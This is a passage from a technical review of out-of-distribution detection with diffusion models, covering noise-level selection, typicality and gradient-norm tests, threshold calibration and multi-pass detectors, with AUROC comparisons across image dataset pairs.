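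At the noisiest level, the network's input contains almost no information about the original representation, so an ideal network would predict the average representation of the given class. Its error would be roughly proportional to the squared distance between the original representation and that class average. This distance is informative because a classifier's training pulls the representations of each class together. For pixels, the distance from an average photograph is much less informative about what an image shows.

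Järve and colleagues give two indirect reasons for choosing this level. Their likelihood scores often separated the data better after the ODE carried the inputs to the noisy end, and diffusion models tend to learn the noisier levels first. The detector was competitive with six leading methods but never the best. On the harder OOD sets, its average AUROC was 0.877 for CIFAR-10, 0.795 for CIFAR-100 and 0.809 for ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. The exact likelihood from the same diffusion model reached only 0.522 on ImageNet-200. These results support the detector as a whole, but they don't show how much the choice of noise level contributes, since the detector also uses class information.

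Some of the remaining disagreement is only about how steps are numbered. If *FirstDiff* keeps the usual schedule endpoints, the last of its 100 levels corresponds to about t = 310 on a 1000-step schedule, close to the middle level that Barkley and colleagues use for photographs. The drone detector in *Diffuse to Detect* adds one step of noise, and the size of that step also depends on the schedule. Comparing signal shares instead of step numbers avoids this confusion if the data have similar variance.

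### Choosing a level from in-distribution data

Tuning the noise level for the highest AUROC requires OOD examples, which an unsupervised detector doesn't have. Two recent detectors set the noise level using rules that need only ID data.

For photographs, Barkley and colleagues plot how much of the signal in CIFAR-10 images survives at each noise level, computed as the energy of the clean images divided by the total energy of images and noise. They choose t = 300, where about 95% of the signal remains by this measure and the curve begins a roughly linear decline. Their main version also uses t = 1 to capture fine detail.

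The 95% figure can't be used as a target signal share for other models. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the signal share ᾱ_t is about 0.40 at t = 300 and 0.95 at about t = 67, so applying the rule by looking for ᾱ_t = 0.95 would give a much lower noise level. The rule also requires judgement, because a smooth curve has no exact point where a linear decline begins.

For simulated robots, Barkley and colleagues use a more definite rule. Training draws noise levels from a log-normal distribution, and they evaluate the detector at the most likely one:

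σ_mode = exp(μ − s²)

where μ and s² are the mean and variance of log σ. The network has had plenty of practice near this level, which is a sensible reason to trust it there. The detector reached an AUROC of 1 on all ten shifts in one suite of movement tasks, so the rule found a level that works. But a perfect result on every shift can't show whether another level would have worked just as well.

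Javid and colleagues instead look for noise levels at which a score is stable. They score held-out ID images at each candidate level and compute the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. They keep the three levels with the smallest values and give the most stable ones the most weight. They apply this rule to their second signal, which measures how the network's internal features respond to small changes in the input. They use a fixed set of levels for the reconstruction error.

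Stability helps because a given increase in the score is easier to notice when scores vary less among ID inputs. But the coefficient of variation doesn't measure how large that increase will be, and a score can be very stable because it hardly depends on the input. In the two-band example, the coefficient is 2.6% at a noise variance of 0.01, 8.8% at 1 and 12.9% at 100. The rule would therefore give 0.01, where the detector misses shift A. With still less noise, the coefficient stays at about 2.6%, but the separation for shift B falls from 3.80 at a variance of 0.01 to 0.70 at 0.001.

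Javid and colleagues limit this risk at the other end of the schedule by considering only low to intermediate noise, because they argue that high noise removes what is specific to an input. Their detector has a high average AUROC, but it combines two signals and several noise levels, so this result does little to show how well the selection rule works on its own.

Their test for choosing which layer of the network to measure could also be used to choose a noise level. They rotate and flip ID images and pick the layer that best separates the altered images from the originals. The altered images stand in for OOD data, so the test needs no real OOD examples. However, the noise level chosen this way would depend on the alterations. Rotation changes the layout of a face but leaves its fine texture mostly intact, so it would favour levels that detect changes in layout.

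### What a preset level costs

Barkley and colleagues provide the most direct estimate of how much AUROC a builder loses by not knowing the shift. They tested their detector at ten noise levels, one at a time, on nine pairs of image sets, using the same diffusion model trained on CelebA. The average AUROC was 0.884 at the preset level of t = 300. Choosing the best level for each pair in hindsight raised it by 0.060, to 0.944.

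| ID set | OOD set | t = 1 | t = 200 | t = 300 | Best of ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.667 | 0.964 | 0.774 | 0.964 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.885 | 0.280 | 0.867 | 0.885 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.768 | 0.756 | 0.460 | 0.768 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.806 | 0.993 | 0.976 | 0.993 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.916 | 0.741 | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Average, all nine pairs | | 0.799 | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.944 |

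More than nine-tenths of the loss from using the preset level comes from the first and third rows, while the preset level is already the best for all three pairs with CelebA as the ID set. Moving from t = 200 to t = 300 raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CelebA from 0.280 to 0.867 and lowers it for the other two CIFAR-10 pairs. The average can therefore vary smoothly with the noise level even when individual pairs change greatly in opposite directions.

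In one respect, 0.060 understates the drop from using a preset noise level. The preset level turned out to have the highest average of the ten, which a rule based on ID data can't guarantee. The drop would have been 0.094 with a preset of t = 200 and 0.164 with t = 100.

In other respects, the 0.060 may be too high. Picking the best of ten results on the same test data favors lucky results as well as suitable noise levels. Some of the variation between levels also seems unrelated to what the noise hides. For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the AUROC falls from 0.768 at t = 1 to 0.557 at t = 3, although the signal share on the schedule of Ho and colleagues only falls from 0.9999 to 0.9996. The detector multiplies its measurement by a sign that it computes from the network's output. In the version that combines t = 1 and t = 300, removing this sign raises the AUROC for the same pair from 0.468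 to 0.863. This pair alone accounts for more than half of the 0.060, so part of that figure may be specific to this detector.

The results of Dauncey and colleagues allow a similar comparison. Choosing the best of their four published levels for each pair, instead of the best single level for each rule, would raise the average from 0.880 to 0.911 for gradient norms and from 0.849 to 0.882 for typicality. These gains of about 0.03 would probably be larger with more levels to choose from, especially in the untested middle of the schedule.

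### A selection procedure

A builder can't tell from ID data which shift will occur, so they have to make some assumption about it. The following procedure makes that assumption explicit and needs no OOD data.

1. **Fix the measurement first.** Decide on the error measure, the decision rule and the number of noise draws, because changing any of them can change the best level.
2. **Spread the candidates over the whole schedule.** Signal shares of 0.99, 0.95, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05 are a reasonable start. On the schedule of Ho and colleagues, they correspond to about t = 28, 67, 145, 260, 397 and 543.
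3. **Remove levels where the noise draw dominates.** Score some held-out ID inputs several times with fresh draws. If the scores of one input vary about as much as the scores of different inputs, add draws, reuse the same draws for every input, or drop the level.
4. **Build stand-ins for the shifts that matter.** Alter held-out ID inputs in ways that resemble the expected problems. For images, blur and compression change fine detail, while rotating the image or rearranging large patches changes the layout. Include changes that make images simpler as well as more complex.
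5. **Measure the separation at every level.** For each kind of alteration, subtract the mean score of the unaltered inputs from that of the altered ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the unaltered scores. A large negative value means that the ranking is inverted and calls for a two-sided decision rule.
6. **Choose the level with the best worst case.** Compare the smallest separation at each level and take the level where it is largest, using absolute values if the decision rule is two-sided. In the two-band example, this gives a noise variance of about 0.45. If one kind of shift is much more likely or more harmful than the others, give it more weight.
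7. **Use a second level if no single one is good enough.** If every level misses an important alteration, pair a low level with a middle or high one and accept the additional forward pass.
8. **Fix the choice before testing on real OOD data.** If the test then shows that another level would have done better, treat that as a reason for a new test on different data.

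## Turning the error into a decision

A detector has to use the noise-prediction error to decide whether to flag an input. The simplest rule flags inputs with high errors, so it misses unfamiliar inputs with low errors. The typicality test flags inputs whose errors are unusually high or low. Dauncey and colleagues replace the error with its gradient with respect to the network's weights, which gives one number per layer instead of one in total.

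### One-sided thresholds

A one-sided rule flags x if S(x) exceeds a threshold τ. In the one-Gaussian example, where OOD inputs have a quarter of the ID variance, ID errors average 1,536 and OOD errors average 960. A threshold of 1,600 gives about 5% false alarms and catches practically no OOD inputs, fewer than flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch. Lowering τ doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to catch the OOD inputs would also flag nearly every ID input.

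Large modern models can also fail. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that the diffusion loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a widely used image generator, is very poor at detecting photographs of textures.

A one-sided rule is still more sensitive when OOD inputs do have higher errors. Suppose ID errors follow a normal distribution and OOD errors are two standard deviations higher on average, with the same spread. At a 5% false alarm rate, a one-sided threshold lies 1.64 standard deviations above the ID average and catches 64% of OOD inputs. A two-sided rule splits its false alarms between both ends, which raises the upper threshold to 1.96 and lowers the detection rate to 52%. This loss in sensitivity is moderate given that the two-sided rule protects against inversion, since the direction in which errors will shift can't be predicted from ID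 data.

### Why high-dimensional samples lie in a thin shell

The typicality test relies on a property of high-dimensional distributions: random draws almost never land near the point of highest density. For a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, the density at distance r from the centre is proportional to e^(−r²/2), which is highest at r = 0. But the volume available at distance r grows in proportion to r^(D−1). The probability of landing at distance r is therefore proportional to

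r^(D−1) · e^(−r²/2)

which peaks at r = √(D−1). For D = 3,072 this is 55.4, and about 95% of draws lie between 54.0 and 56.8. The density at the centre is about e^1,536 times the density on this shell, yet in practice no draw lands anywhere near it.

The shell is thin because the squared distance is a sum of 3,072 independent contributions, whose random variations mostly cancel. The noise-prediction error is also a sum over all the pixel values. In the Gaussian example it stays close to its average for the same reason, so an unusually low error is as suspicious as an unusually high one.

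### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this observation into a test. For a batch of M inputs, their anomaly score is

| (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H |

where H is the model's entropy. They estimate H with the average of −log p(x) over the training images, which worked markedly better in their experiments than the average over images sampled from the model.

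The version for a single term replaces the negative log-likelihood with the noise-prediction error:

A(x) = | S(x) − μ |

where μ is the average error on held-out ID data. In the one-Gaussian example, the gap of −0.1875 per value adds up to −576 over 3,072 values, or 14.7 ID standard deviations. A two-sided rule with 5% false alarms flags errors below 1,459 or above 1,613, so it catches essentially every OOD input. It also flags the all-zero input, whose expected error is only 768.

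The distance from the average treats an error of μ + 50 the same as one of μ − 50, which loses information if ID errors have a long tail on one side. Barkley and colleagues handle this by fitting a smooth density to their statistic on ID inputs and using the density's negative logarithm as the anomaly score. They measure a different quantity, but the same method would work for a noise-prediction error.

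### Where typicality fails

The separation of 14.7 standard deviations is far better than one should expect on photographs, because the example assumes that every ID input is equally hard to denoise, apart from chance. Real ID images range from clear skies to dense foliage, and the resulting differences in difficulty don't average out over pixels. If the expected error varied between ID images by 10%, the standard deviation would rise from 39 to about 158, and the same gap would be only 3.6 standard deviations. With 40% variation, the gap would be less than one standard deviation.

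*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) makes a related objection. The thin shell has a clear meaning for distributions with independent components, but it's difficult to define a typical set that concentrates in the same way for general distributions. The paper concluded that nobody had yet successfully applied typicality to single inputs from such distributions.

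The test also can't detect OOD inputs whose average error matches the ID average. Nalisnick and colleagues found such a match in the likelihoods of a Glow model trained on CelebA and tested on CIFAR-10. As a group, the CIFAR-10 images were closer to the expected value than the CelebA test images. Another type of model, trained on FashionMNIST, had the same problem with images of letters. The test flagged only 1% of OOD batches, about the intended false-alarm rate, whether a batch contained 2 images or 25.

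The AUROC can even fall below 0.5. Suppose ID and OOD errors have the same average, but the OOD errors vary half as much. The OOD errors then tend to lie closer to μ than the ID errors do, and the AUROC is about 0.30. This could easily happen when the training set is varied and the OOD images resemble one another, as with a model trained on ImageNet32 photographs and tested on CelebA faces.

These failures all come from reducing an input to one number. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) argues that typicality and several other corrections to the likelihood discard most of the information inside the model by doing this.

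### What the gradient adds

The gradient of the error shows how a small change in each weight would change the error on an input. Training ends when these gradients roughly cancel over the training data, but training does nothing to make them cancel over unfamiliar data.

The Gaussian example needs only one weight to show this. Let the denoiser be x̂ = a · x_t, with the ideal value a = √0.5. The derivative of the squared error with respect to a is

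g = √0.5 · Σ(ε² − x²)

where the sum runs over all 3,072 values. On ID inputs, x² and ε² both average 1, so g averages zero, with a standard deviation of 78. On OOD inputs, x² averages only 0.25, and g averages about 1,629, or 20.8 ID standard deviations.

With more weights, the gradient can detect shifts that leave the average error unchanged. Suppose half the values of an OOD input have variance 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The expected error is still 1,536, so the typicality test is almost useless. But if the denoiser has a separate weight for each half, the two derivatives average −543 and +543, each 9.8 ID standard deviations from zero. If both halves shared a single weight, the two contributions would cancel and the gradient would not detect the shift. How much the gradient helps therefore depends on which values each weight acts on.

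### Measuring the size of a gradient

A network has millions of derivatives, and a large value is unremarkable for a weight whose derivative is always large. The Fisher information matrix corrects for this. With g now standing for the gradient of the log-likelihood with respect to all the weights, the matrix is

F = E[g gᵀ]

where the average runs over inputs drawn from the model. The size of one input's gradient is then gᵀF⁻¹g. For a single weight this is g²/F, the squared number of standard deviations from zero. If the squared error stands in for the log-likelihood, the first Gaussian example gives an average of 1 for ID inputs and about 430 for OOD inputs.

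One can also arrive at the same formula by considering retraining. Montazeran and Köthe (2025) explain in *OOD Detection with immature Models* that one could retrain the model with the new input included and measure how much the fit to that input changes. Retraining for every input would take far too much computation, but gᵀF⁻¹g approximates this change without retraining.

F is itself far too large to compute. The CIFAR-10 network of Ho and colleagues has about 36 million weights, so its Fisher matrix would have about 1.3 quadrillion entries. Dauncey and colleagues found that the entries on the diagonal are large compared with the others. They therefore treat the matrix as if, within each layer l, it were a constant c_l times the identity matrix. The size of the layer's gradient becomes ‖g_l‖²/c_l, and its logarithm is

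log ‖g_l‖² − log c_l

Nobody needs to know c_l, because it shifts the logarithm by the same amount for every input. The full procedure is:

1. Compute the single term for an input, with one forward pass.
2. Run one backward pass to get its gradient with respect to all the weights.
3. For each layer, compute f_l = log ‖g_l‖², where g_l is that layer's part of the gradient.
4. On held-out ID data, find the mean m_l and standard deviation s_l of each f_l.
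5. For a new input, add up the negative log-densities of the fitted Gaussians: Σ [ (f_l − m_l)² / (2s_l²) + log s_l ] plus a constant.

Only the squared deviations vary between inputs. If an input lies 1, 0 and 3 standard deviations from the means of three layers, these deviations contribute (1 + 0 + 9)/2 = 5 to the anomaly score. The rule is two-sided, like the typicality test, so a gradient that is unusually small for its layer also raises the score.

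Taking logarithms makes a Gaussian fit reasonable. If a layer's derivatives were independent and Gaussian with equal variances, their squared norm would follow a chi-squared distribution, and its logarithm would be close to Gaussian for a large layer.

Adding up the layers treats them as independent, but the evidence that they are is mixed. Dauncey and colleagues found only weak correlations between layers. Montazeran and Köthe, who applied the method to Glow, found that adjacent layers are highly correlated and that the total has a long right tail. The tail doesn't raise the false-alarm rate if the threshold is a quantile of the ID totals. But correlation distorts the ranking, because the sum counts the same deviation twice when two layers always move together.

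### Dependence on how the data are encoded

Part of the appeal of gradients is that they avoid a problem with densities. An invertible function f that re-encodes an image loses no information, but it stretches some regions of the input space and compresses others. The log-density changes accordingly:

log p_new(f(x)) = log p(x) − log |det J_f(x)|

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of f. If f squares every pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, an image with all its values at 0.1 gains 2.3 bits per dimension, and one with all its values at 0.9 loses 0.8. This is also why recoding colours by hue, saturation and brightness changed the likelihoods of some CIFAR-10 images far more than others in Dauncey and colleagues' calculation.

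Le Lan and Dinh argue that an anomaly detector with unlimited data and capacity should give the same answers under every continuous, invertible encoding. Neither a density threshold nor a typicality test meets this requirement. Under weak conditions, some encoding makes the ID distribution uniform, so every input has density 1 and is exactly typical, although the images haven't changed.

The gradient escapes because log |det J_f(x)| doesn't contain the weights θ. Differentiating both sides with respect to θ removes it:

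∇_θ log p_new(f(x)) = ∇_θ log p(x)

The layer norms are therefore the same under both encodings, as Dauncey and colleagues prove. This assumes that the same model is carried over into the new encoding. A new network trained on hue, saturation and brightness will have different weights and gradients.

Replacing F with a multiple of the identity also makes the measure depend on how the network is parameterized. Multiplying some of a layer's weights by ten and their inputs by a tenth leaves every output unchanged but alters the relative sizes of the derivatives. The exact Fisher measure would correct for this, but the simplified one does so only if the rescaling affects the whole layer equally.

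It is unclear whether the invariance holds for terms above L_0. The proof concerns the gradient of a log-density of the clean image, and L_0 contains such a log-density, log p_θ(x | x_1). The higher terms are KL divergences between distributions of noised images. Gaussian noise added to hue and brightness produces different images from Gaussian noise added to red, green and blue, so it isn't obvious which noised images a re-encoded model should use. It could use the original ones, but someone building a model in the new encoding would normally add the noise in that encoding. The same difficulty arises in practice at t = 1, though with very little noise.

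### The cost of the backward pass

A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient rule takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per input, while the typicality test takes one. Both require far less computation than the full bound, whose gradient would take the equivalent of about 3,000 forward passes.

Running the rule can be slower than this count suggests. Standard software sums the gradients over a batch of images, but a detector that tests images individually needs a separate gradient for each one. That requires a backward pass per image or special code, and each gradient has as many entries as the network has weights. A comparison at equal compute would also allow the typicality test three forward passes, for instance at three noise levels.

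### Results on 20 dataset pairs

The averages below cover all 20 pairs in Dauncey and colleagues' main experiment with diffusion models, using one noise draw at t = 1.

| Average AUROC | Single images | Batches of five |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality test | 0.704 | 0.813 |
| Layer-wise gradient norms | 0.726 | 0.879 |

On single images, the 0.022 difference is too small to show that gradients are better, since the batch averages changed by as much as 0.05 in a repeat run. The 0.066 difference for batches is somewhat stronger evidence.

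The pairs on which each rule fails differ more than the averages do. On single images, typicality has an AUROC below 0.5 on six pairs:

- trained on GTSRB and tested on SVHN, CelebA or CIFAR-10
- trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CelebA
- trained on ImageNet32 and tested on CelebA or CIFAR-10

The gradient rule falls below 0.5 only on the two ImageNet32 pairs. This is probably the best evidence in these results that the gradients contain information the error lacks.

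However, the gradient rule does much worse on the best-known inverted pair. For a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, its AUROC is 0.557, against 0.901 for typicality. One possible reason is that Dauncey and colleagues take the square root of the error, which removes the error's overall size from the gradient, and that size is the main way to distinguish SVHN images. The logarithm of the error could be added as a feature alongside those from the layers with almost no extra computation, although this would need testing.

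Typicality tests on single images perform similarly with other models. Javid and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.701 over 12 dataset pairs for a typicality test that they group separately from the diffusion-based detectors. It also falls below chance for CIFAR-10 against CelebA, at 0.469. The gradient rule scored below chance on that pair too, at 0.414, when Montazeran and Köthe applied it to a fully trained Glow model.

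Their main finding is that partly trained models often do as well as fully trained ones. With SVHN as the training set and ImageNet32 as the OOD set, the AUROC on single images was 0.983 after 10 passes through the training data and 0.909 after 250. This counts against the argument that ID gradients are small because training has reached an optimum. But the reported stopping point varies with the training set and batch size, which suggests that they chose it by its OOD detection results. Someone building a detector without OOD data couldn't do that. Stopping early also sometimes lowered the AUROC. With ImageNet32 as the training set and SVHN as the OOD set, it was 0.895 after 40 passes and 0.999 after 250.

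### Why batches are easier

Testing a batch is easier than testing a single image because all the images in the batch are known to come from the same source. Averaging the errors of five independent images leaves the shift between ID and OOD unchanged but divides the standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2.

For normal distributions with equal spread, whose averages differ by δ standard deviations, the AUROC of the typicality test is

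Φ(δ/√2)² + (1 − Φ(δ/√2))²

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With δ = 1, this gives 0.64 for single images. A batch of five raises δ to 2.24 and the AUROC to 0.89, with no improvement in the model or the measurement.

The effect was large in Nalisnick and colleagues' experiments with Glow, where they aimed for 1% false alarms:

| Trained on | Tested on | Flagged, batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
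|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even with 150 images in each.

Gradients can benefit in a further way. Montazeran and Köthe add up the losses of the five images before taking the gradient, so the images' gradients can reinforce or cancel one another. For b images, the expected squared norm is

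b · V + b² · ‖ḡ‖²

where ḡ is the average gradient for that kind of image and V is the average squared distance of individual gradients from it. Suppose V = 1 and ‖ḡ‖² = 0 for ID images, and V = 0.7 and ‖ḡ‖² = 0.2 for OOD images. A single OOD image then has the smaller gradient, at 0.9 against 1. For a batch of five the order reverses, with 8.5 for OOD images and 5 for ID images. This might explain why the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 went from an AUROC of 0.414 on single CelebA images to 0.914 on batches.

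Whether a batch result is relevant depends on the application. Someone checking whether a camera has developed a fault can collect several frames, but a website screening uploads from different people has to judge each image separately. If only one image in a batch of five is OOD, averaging divides the shift in error by 5 but the standard deviation by only 2.2, so the batch test is worse than testing each image on its own.

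### Setting the threshold

All three rules can set their threshold at a quantile of anomaly scores on ID data. These calibration inputs should be separate from the training data and from the data used to estimate μ, m_l and s_l. The detector should score them exactly as it will score new inputs, with the same noise level, noise draws and batch size.

With n calibration scores sorted from lowest to highest and a target false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at rank (1−α)(n+1), rounded up. For n = 999 and α = 5%, this is the 950th score. A new ID input's score is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places among the calibration scores, and 50 of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%. For the typicality test, the calibration scores are the distances A(x), so one threshold covers both unusually high and unusually low errors.

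The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 999 calibration inputs, the actual rate for a particular threshold usually lies between about 3.6% and 6.4%, and with 99 it can easily be 2% or 9%. The 5% also applies only if new ID inputs resemble the calibration inputs.

To set a threshold for batches, Nalisnick and colleagues draw many random batches from a held-out set, with replacement, and take the 99th percentile of the batches' anomaly scores. In their tests on FashionMNIST, this gave false-alarm rates between 1% and 5% instead of the intended 1%, so it's worth checking the threshold on another set of in-distribution data before relying on it.

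### What an alarm means when OOD inputs are rare

A 5% false-alarm rate can still make nearly every alarm false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of OOD inputs, and one input in a thousand is OOD. Among 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are ID. The detector flags 80 of the first group and 4,995 of the second, so the share of alarms that are right is

80 / (80 + 4,995) ≈ 1.6%

Even catching all 100 OOD inputs would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2.0%. For half the alarms to be correct at 80% detection, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. A calibration set of 1,000 ID inputs is much too small to set a threshold for that rate, since on average fewer than one of them would score above it.

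An AUROC that looks high may not be enough either. If anomaly scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, catching 80% of OOD inputs requires an AUROC of about 0.96 at a 5% false-alarm rate and about 0.998 at a 0.08% rate. Both rules' average AUROCs in Dauncey and colleagues' experiment are well below 0.96.

A builder can reduce false alarms by sending the inputs that a fast rule flags to a slower test. If the fast rule flags about 5% of inputs, a slower test that takes 1,000 forward passes adds about 50 passes per input on average. The slower test can remove many false alarms only if its mistakes differ from those of the fast rule, and it can't recover the OOD inputs that the fast rule let through.

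## What further measurements add, and what they cost

When a single noise-prediction error ranks inputs in the wrong order, a detector can take more measurements from the same network. The simplest detectors compare the errors at several noise levels. Others run complete reconstructions, measure how the network's output responds to small changes in the input, or examine features inside the network. These methods require the equivalent of about four to 10,000 forward passes per image, and the detectors that use the most computation aren't the most accurate.

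### Errors at several noise levels

An image's complexity affects its error most at low noise, so Goodier and Campbell subtract the low-noise part of the loss from the whole. Their complexity-corrected likelihood ratio starts from the average loss up to a noise level k:

L_{<k} = (1/k) Σ_{t≤k} w(t) · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖₁, where w(t) = 0.5 + t/T

The subscript 1 marks a sum of absolute differences. Goodier and Campbell also train with this loss, because earlier work found that it makes generated samples less diverse, and they want a model that stays close to its training data. The weight w(t) rises from 0.5 to 1.5, so errors at high noise count for more.

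The ratio itself is L_{<k} − L_{<T}, which should be low for OOD images, so the anomaly score is L_{<T} − L_{<k}. With k = T/2, this is half the difference between the average weighted loss over the noisier half of the levels and the average over the less noisy half. Some invented numbers show what the subtraction does:

| Image | Loss, less noisy half | Loss, noisier half | Total, L_{<T} | L_{<T} − L_{<k} |
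|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Unfamiliar and simple | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.16 | −0.04 |
| Unfamiliar and complex | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.26 | −0.14 |

The total loss ranks the simple unfamiliar image as more familiar than the familiar one. The subtraction corrects this, but it also gives the complex unfamiliar image a lower score than the familiar one, even though the total loss had ranked those two correctly.

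Goodier and Campbell tested the ratio only on pairs where the OOD images are the simpler ones. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the ratio raised the AUROC from 0.784 for the total loss to 1.000 at four of the five values of k they tried. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.964. This second gain is less certain because the 0.964 is the best of five results on the test images (the others lie between 0.947 and 0.960) and the 0.941 is hard to reconcile with their own loss curves.

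The algorithm evaluates 100 evenly spaced noise levels, then repeats the whole set T/k more times to get a steadier estimate of the low-noise part. This takes 300 passes for k = T/2 and 2,100 for k = T/20. The repeats use only the levels up to k, so skipping the others would reduce the total to about 200 passes for any k.

Multiscale score matching, which Mahmood, Oliva and Styner published in 2021, measures the norm of the log-density gradient at several noise levels and models how these norms vary together on ID data, instead of combining the levels by a rule fixed in advance. This can reveal inputs whose norms are ordinary individually but unusual in combination. Suppose the norms at two levels have a correlation of 0.9 on ID inputs, and a new input is one standard deviation above average at one level and one below at the other. The pair's Mahalanobis distance from the ID mean is √(2/0.1),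 or about 4.5.

This takes little computation and seems to work well. *GEPC* (Rouzoumka, Pinsolle and colleagues, 2026) lists an average AUROC of 0.928 for the method with 10 passes, the highest of the eight diffusion-based detectors it compares. All eight use one model trained on CelebA, whichever image set counts as familiar, and the figures for the other methods come from earlier papers. None of the nine dataset pairs has CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, which leaves out some of the hardest cases.

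### Full reconstructions and inpainting

The first diffusion-based detectors used more computation. Graham and colleagues' detector, which later papers call DDPM-OOD, adds noise to an image at many levels, runs the reverse process from each one, and compares every result with the original. It combines the squared error with LPIPS, a perceptual distance, so it can detect a change in content that barely alters the pixel values. The repeated steps also give the network more chances to make an unfamiliar image resemble its training data.

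Liu and colleagues' 2023 detector, LMD, uses inpainting. It hides part of the image and has the diffusion model fill the gap, then repeats this and takes the median perceptual distance between the original and the filled-in versions. This tests whether the model can predict the hidden part of an image from the visible part, whereas a single denoising error measures how well the network removes noise from content that is still partly visible.

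In Javid and colleagues' benchmark for DUO, DDPM-OOD took 350 passes and 3.62 seconds per image, while LMD took 10,000 passes and 190.85 seconds. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DDPM-OOD reached an AUROC of 0.944, while a one-step reconstruction error summed over five noise levels reached only 0.148. Full reconstructions can therefore remove a severe inversion.

Further measurements don't always help. With a model trained on ImageNet photographs at 64×64 pixels and SVHN as the OOD set, DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 0.208. LMD reached 0.901 on the same pair, but 0.486 when the OOD set was photographs of textures.

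### Gradients along a path, and curvature

DiffPath, which Heng, Thiery and Soh introduced in 2024, follows the probability-flow ODE from the image towards noise in about ten steps. It measures the size of the predicted noise along the way and how quickly the prediction changes between steps. Two images with the same error at one noise level can follow very different paths.

The method can also use one diffusion model for many in-distribution (ID) datasets, since the builder only has to measure the path statistics on each new one. But these statistics aren't consistently higher or lower for out-of-distribution inputs than for ID inputs. Shoushtari and colleagues found that both the size of the predicted noise and its rate of change were lower on SVHN than on CIFAR-10, so a one-sided threshold would fail.

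SCOPED, the detector of Barkley and colleagues, compares the gradient with the curvature of the log-density. With s for the log-density gradient of the noised input, its basic quantity is

‖s‖² / (−tr ∇s)

The denominator adds up how sharply the log-density curves downwards in every direction. Integration by parts shows that, for a smooth density, the numerator and denominator have the same average over ID inputs. For a Gaussian with variance v in D dimensions, the ratio is ‖x‖²/(Dv), which is close to 1 for the Gaussian's own samples whatever v is.

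The ratio between the gradient and the curvature is useful when some familiar images lie in sharper regions of the density than others. Both quantities tend to be large in sharper regions, so dividing one by the other removes much of the difference between images. A detector that used only the gradient would have to accept a wide range of values as normal.

The ratio adds nothing when the curvature is the same everywhere. In the earlier example of OOD inputs with a quarter of the ID variance, the ratio at ᾱ_t = 0.5 averages 1 for ID inputs and 0.625 for OOD inputs. These averages are 14.7 ID standard deviations apart, the same separation that the typicality test achieves with a single pass.

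Rouzoumka and colleagues report that SCOPED requires two forward passes and two Jacobian-vector products. Each Jacobian-vector product gives the derivative of the network's output in a chosen direction and takes about as much computation as a forward pass. In their comparison, SCOPED has an average AUROC of 0.892, compared with 0.918 for DiffPath.

### Posterior covariance

Many clean images could have produced a given noised image. Ideally, the network's reconstruction is their average, and the posterior covariance describes how much they differ. EigenScore uses this spread as its anomaly score, on the assumption that a model is less certain about unfamiliar inputs.

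If the noised image is x_t = x + σz, where z is standard Gaussian noise, a result called Miyasawa's identity gives the covariance from the derivative of the reconstruction:

Cov[x | x_t] = σ² · ∂x̂/∂x_t

Suppose that raising one noised pixel value by 0.01 raises its reconstruction by 0.008. The derivative is 0.8, so the posterior variance of that pixel is 0.8σ². The reconstruction depends heavily on the noisy value because the network's training provides little other information about the pixel.

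The eigenvalues of this covariance are the variances along its principal directions. For an ideal denoiser, their sum, averaged over ID data, equals the average squared error on that data. Shoushtari and colleagues keep only the three largest eigenvalues, arguing that the small ones mostly reflect noise and hide the differences between inputs. Their detector standardises the sum of these three at each noise level, then adds the standardised values across levels.

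The posterior covariance can rank inputs correctly where the error does not. In the earlier two-sheet example, where heavy noise inverts the errors, the OOD inputs lie midway between the sheets. That is also where the denoiser is least certain which sheet an input came from. The average posterior variance across the sheets, with m for the distance from the middle to either sheet, is:

| Distance between sheets, in noise standard deviations | ID | OOD |
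|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 m² | 0.83 m² |
| 2 | 0.45 m² | 0.61 m² |
| 4 | 0.07 m² | 0.36 m² |

The OOD inputs have higher variance in every row, even the first two, where the errors are inverted. Javid and colleagues prove that this holds at every noise level between clean data and pure noise, although the difference shrinks towards zero as the noise increases.

However, the posterior covariance can't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs in the Gaussian example, because the ideal denoiser there multiplies every input by the same constant and so has the same derivative everywhere. A simple two-sided test on the error separates them almost perfectly. The covariance is therefore a useful addition to the error but can't replace it.

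Shoushtari and colleagues found an average AUROC of 0.834 for EigenScore and 0.652 for the reconstruction error on 12 dataset pairs, using the same five noise levels for every pair. Their headline figure for EigenScore is 0.869, but to get it they chose the noise levels and the way of combining noise draws separately for each pair, on validation sets that contained OOD images. The 0.834 is therefore a fairer guide to what an unsupervised detector can achieve.

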